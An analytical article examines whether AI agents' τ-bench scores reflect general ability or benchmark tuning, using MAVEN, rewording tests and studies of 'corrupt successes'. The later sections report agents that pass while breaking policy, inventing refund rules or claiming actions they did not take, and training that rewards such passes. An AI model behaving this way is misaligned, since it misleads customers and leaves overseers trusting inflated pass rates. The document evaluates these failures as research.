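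An agent that follows an airline's policy well should be wary of the second customer, so failures like that suggest high scores in the older domains don't fully carry over. But Sierra attributes only about 4% of failures to this kind of trust. Inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions account for about 23%, and rules that depend on one another account for about 14.5%.

The gap between telecom and banking scores is weak evidence of tuning. Banking tasks take 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33, and the final database has to match exactly, so a model with no benchmark-specific training might show the same gap. To detect tuning, a tester would need a new domain about as hard as telecom.

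The rise in banking scores since the launch supports the case for general ability. GPT-5.5 later scored 37.4% in Sierra's comparison and up to 45.8% in Jain and Sandhu's study, although different test conditions may account for some of the increase. The tasks have been public since March 2026, so banking scores become less useful as a test of transfer with each new model.

### Two models with the same telecom score and very different results elsewhere

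Giving the same harder test to models with similar telecom scores avoids part of the difficulty problem. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) provides such a test, MAVEN, which has 100 mathematics and physics problem templates. The agent must use tools for every calculation and may call only one tool per response. GPT-4.1 grades the results.

| Model | τ²-bench telecom | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|
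| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 32% |
| o4-mini | 46.5% | 38% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 score about one point apart in telecom but 38 points apart on MAVEN. GPT-5 also scores below o4-mini on MAVEN, although o4-mini's telecom score is less than half of GPT-5's. The paper suggests that some models' high scores on existing benchmarks may reflect overfitting.

A more ordinary explanation for GPT-5's result is that it didn't work in the way the test demanded. It lost many of its points for how it used the tools, and a strong model may do a simple calculation itself, which MAVEN forbids. When the researchers added their own reasoning software to GPT-5, its score rose to 66% without any further training, which suggests it already had much of the ability the problems required.

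The study has other weaknesses. CoreThink, the company that supported the research, sells the reasoning software used by the top-ranked model on MAVEN, which finished one problem ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also lists identical scores on τ-bench and τ²-bench for six of its eight systems, in both airline and retail. Separate runs would almost never produce that, so the paper probably lists some scores under the wrong version. Physics problems are also very different from customer service. MAVEN shows that a telecom score is a poor guide to other kinds of tool use, but it doesn't show that OpenAI tuned GPT-5 to telecom.

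### What happens when the wording changes

A model that has learned particular tasks by their wording should do worse when someone rewords them. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write five versions of each task's instructions without changing their meaning. They divided each agent's score on the reworded tasks by its original score and capped the result at 1. Across the full set of 50 airline tasks, the 13 agents listed in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* kept between 77% and 100% of their original scores, with an average of 89%.

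The loss could have causes other than memorization. A reworded instruction can be less clear than the original, and because the ratio is capped at 1, luck can lower it but can't raise it past that. Still, most agents lost more from rewording than from the tool failures that the researchers introduced on purpose, which is odd because rewording leaves the task the same.

The results for two OpenAI models on the 26 airline tasks without known faults are more useful, because both models had the same tasks and scaffold. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a score of 60.3%, and the model kept 87% of that score after rewording. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5%, with no loss after rewording. Changes to the prompts or repairs to the tasks can't explain the rise of 19.2 points.

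Reasoning settings might explain some of the rise. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 67.7% for GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting, which would leave a rise of 11.8 points. That is still more than chance would usually produce on these tasks. The remaining explanations are a more capable model and training on similar tasks.

GPT-5.5's perfect ratio shows that its higher score doesn't depend on the exact wording, but it can't distinguish between those two candidates. Rewording leaves the customer's name, the reservations, the policy and the right answer unchanged, so a model trained on the task could still recognize it. Changing the facts would be a stronger test. For instance, if the customer had booked 30 hours ago instead of 21, the correct answer would change from cancelling the ticket to refusing, and a memorized answer would fail.

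GPT-5.2's drop with the new wording could plausibly be chance, because it may amount to only six conversations. The published figures fit three runs of the 26 tasks, in which the model would have passed 47 of 78 conversations with the original wording and 41 with the new one.

### Passes that break the procedure

A model can also get better at leaving the database in the correct final state without getting better at customer service. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a conversation a "corrupt success" if it passes even though the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer. For example, an agent might invent a refund policy and still make the correct booking.

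They ran three models on the retail and airline tasks, with four trials per task and GPT-4.1 as the customer. GPT-5 then judged each conversation, with the company's policy and the expected solution to hand. To count as a clean pass, a conversation had to pass τ-bench and meet six conditions:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- It had done what it claimed to have done.
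- It reported prices, dates and other data correctly.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's direct questions.

| Model | Domain | Passed | Clean passes | Share of passes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
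| Mistral Large 3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral Large 3 beats Kimi K2 Thinking by seven points on the ordinary score but trails it by eleven when only clean passes count. Reliability falls even further, with pass^4 for the best model in either domain, GPT-5 in retail, dropping from 58% to 24% when only clean passes count.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 rejected airline passes by hand and agreed with the judge on about 95% of them, so the violations they found are mostly real. Some of the mistaken rejections were over wording, such as when an agent said "forfeited" where the policy said "non-refundable". However, the study weights all violations equally, so a slightly wrong statement counts as much as an unauthorized booking.

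GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, and it had the best result. The manual checks mainly covered violations the judge had reported, so they would not reveal violations it had missed. If GPT-5 missed more of its own violations than those of other models, its true share of corrupt successes is higher than 27%.

Zhao and colleagues rewarded their models only for completing the task. They also removed τ-bench's check that the agent had told the customer the required information, because it hindered learning. This kind of training rewards a corrupt success as much as a clean one. If a developer published its overall and clean pass rates from before and after training, readers could see whether the clean rate had risen as much as the overall rate.

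Telecom may be especially prone to this problem, since its grading depends only on whether the phone works. Kang and colleagues classified the rules in each domain's policy and found that 27 of 50 telecom rules require steps in a set order, compared with 2 of 43 in airline and 1 of 28 in retail. Two of the researchers then wrote checklists for 40 telecom tasks, covering steps such as diagnosing the fault before changing a setting and verifying the repair at the end. With GPT-5.4 in a plain loop, 79 of 160 conversations passed the benchmark, but only 28 of those satisfied every item on the checklist.

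They also tested a safeguard called PolicyGuard, which checks an agent's action against the policy before the action can change the company's records. With it, the number of passes on the same tasks rose from 79 to 88, while the number that followed the full procedure fell from 28 to 21. A launch table would have shown only the rise in passes. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.
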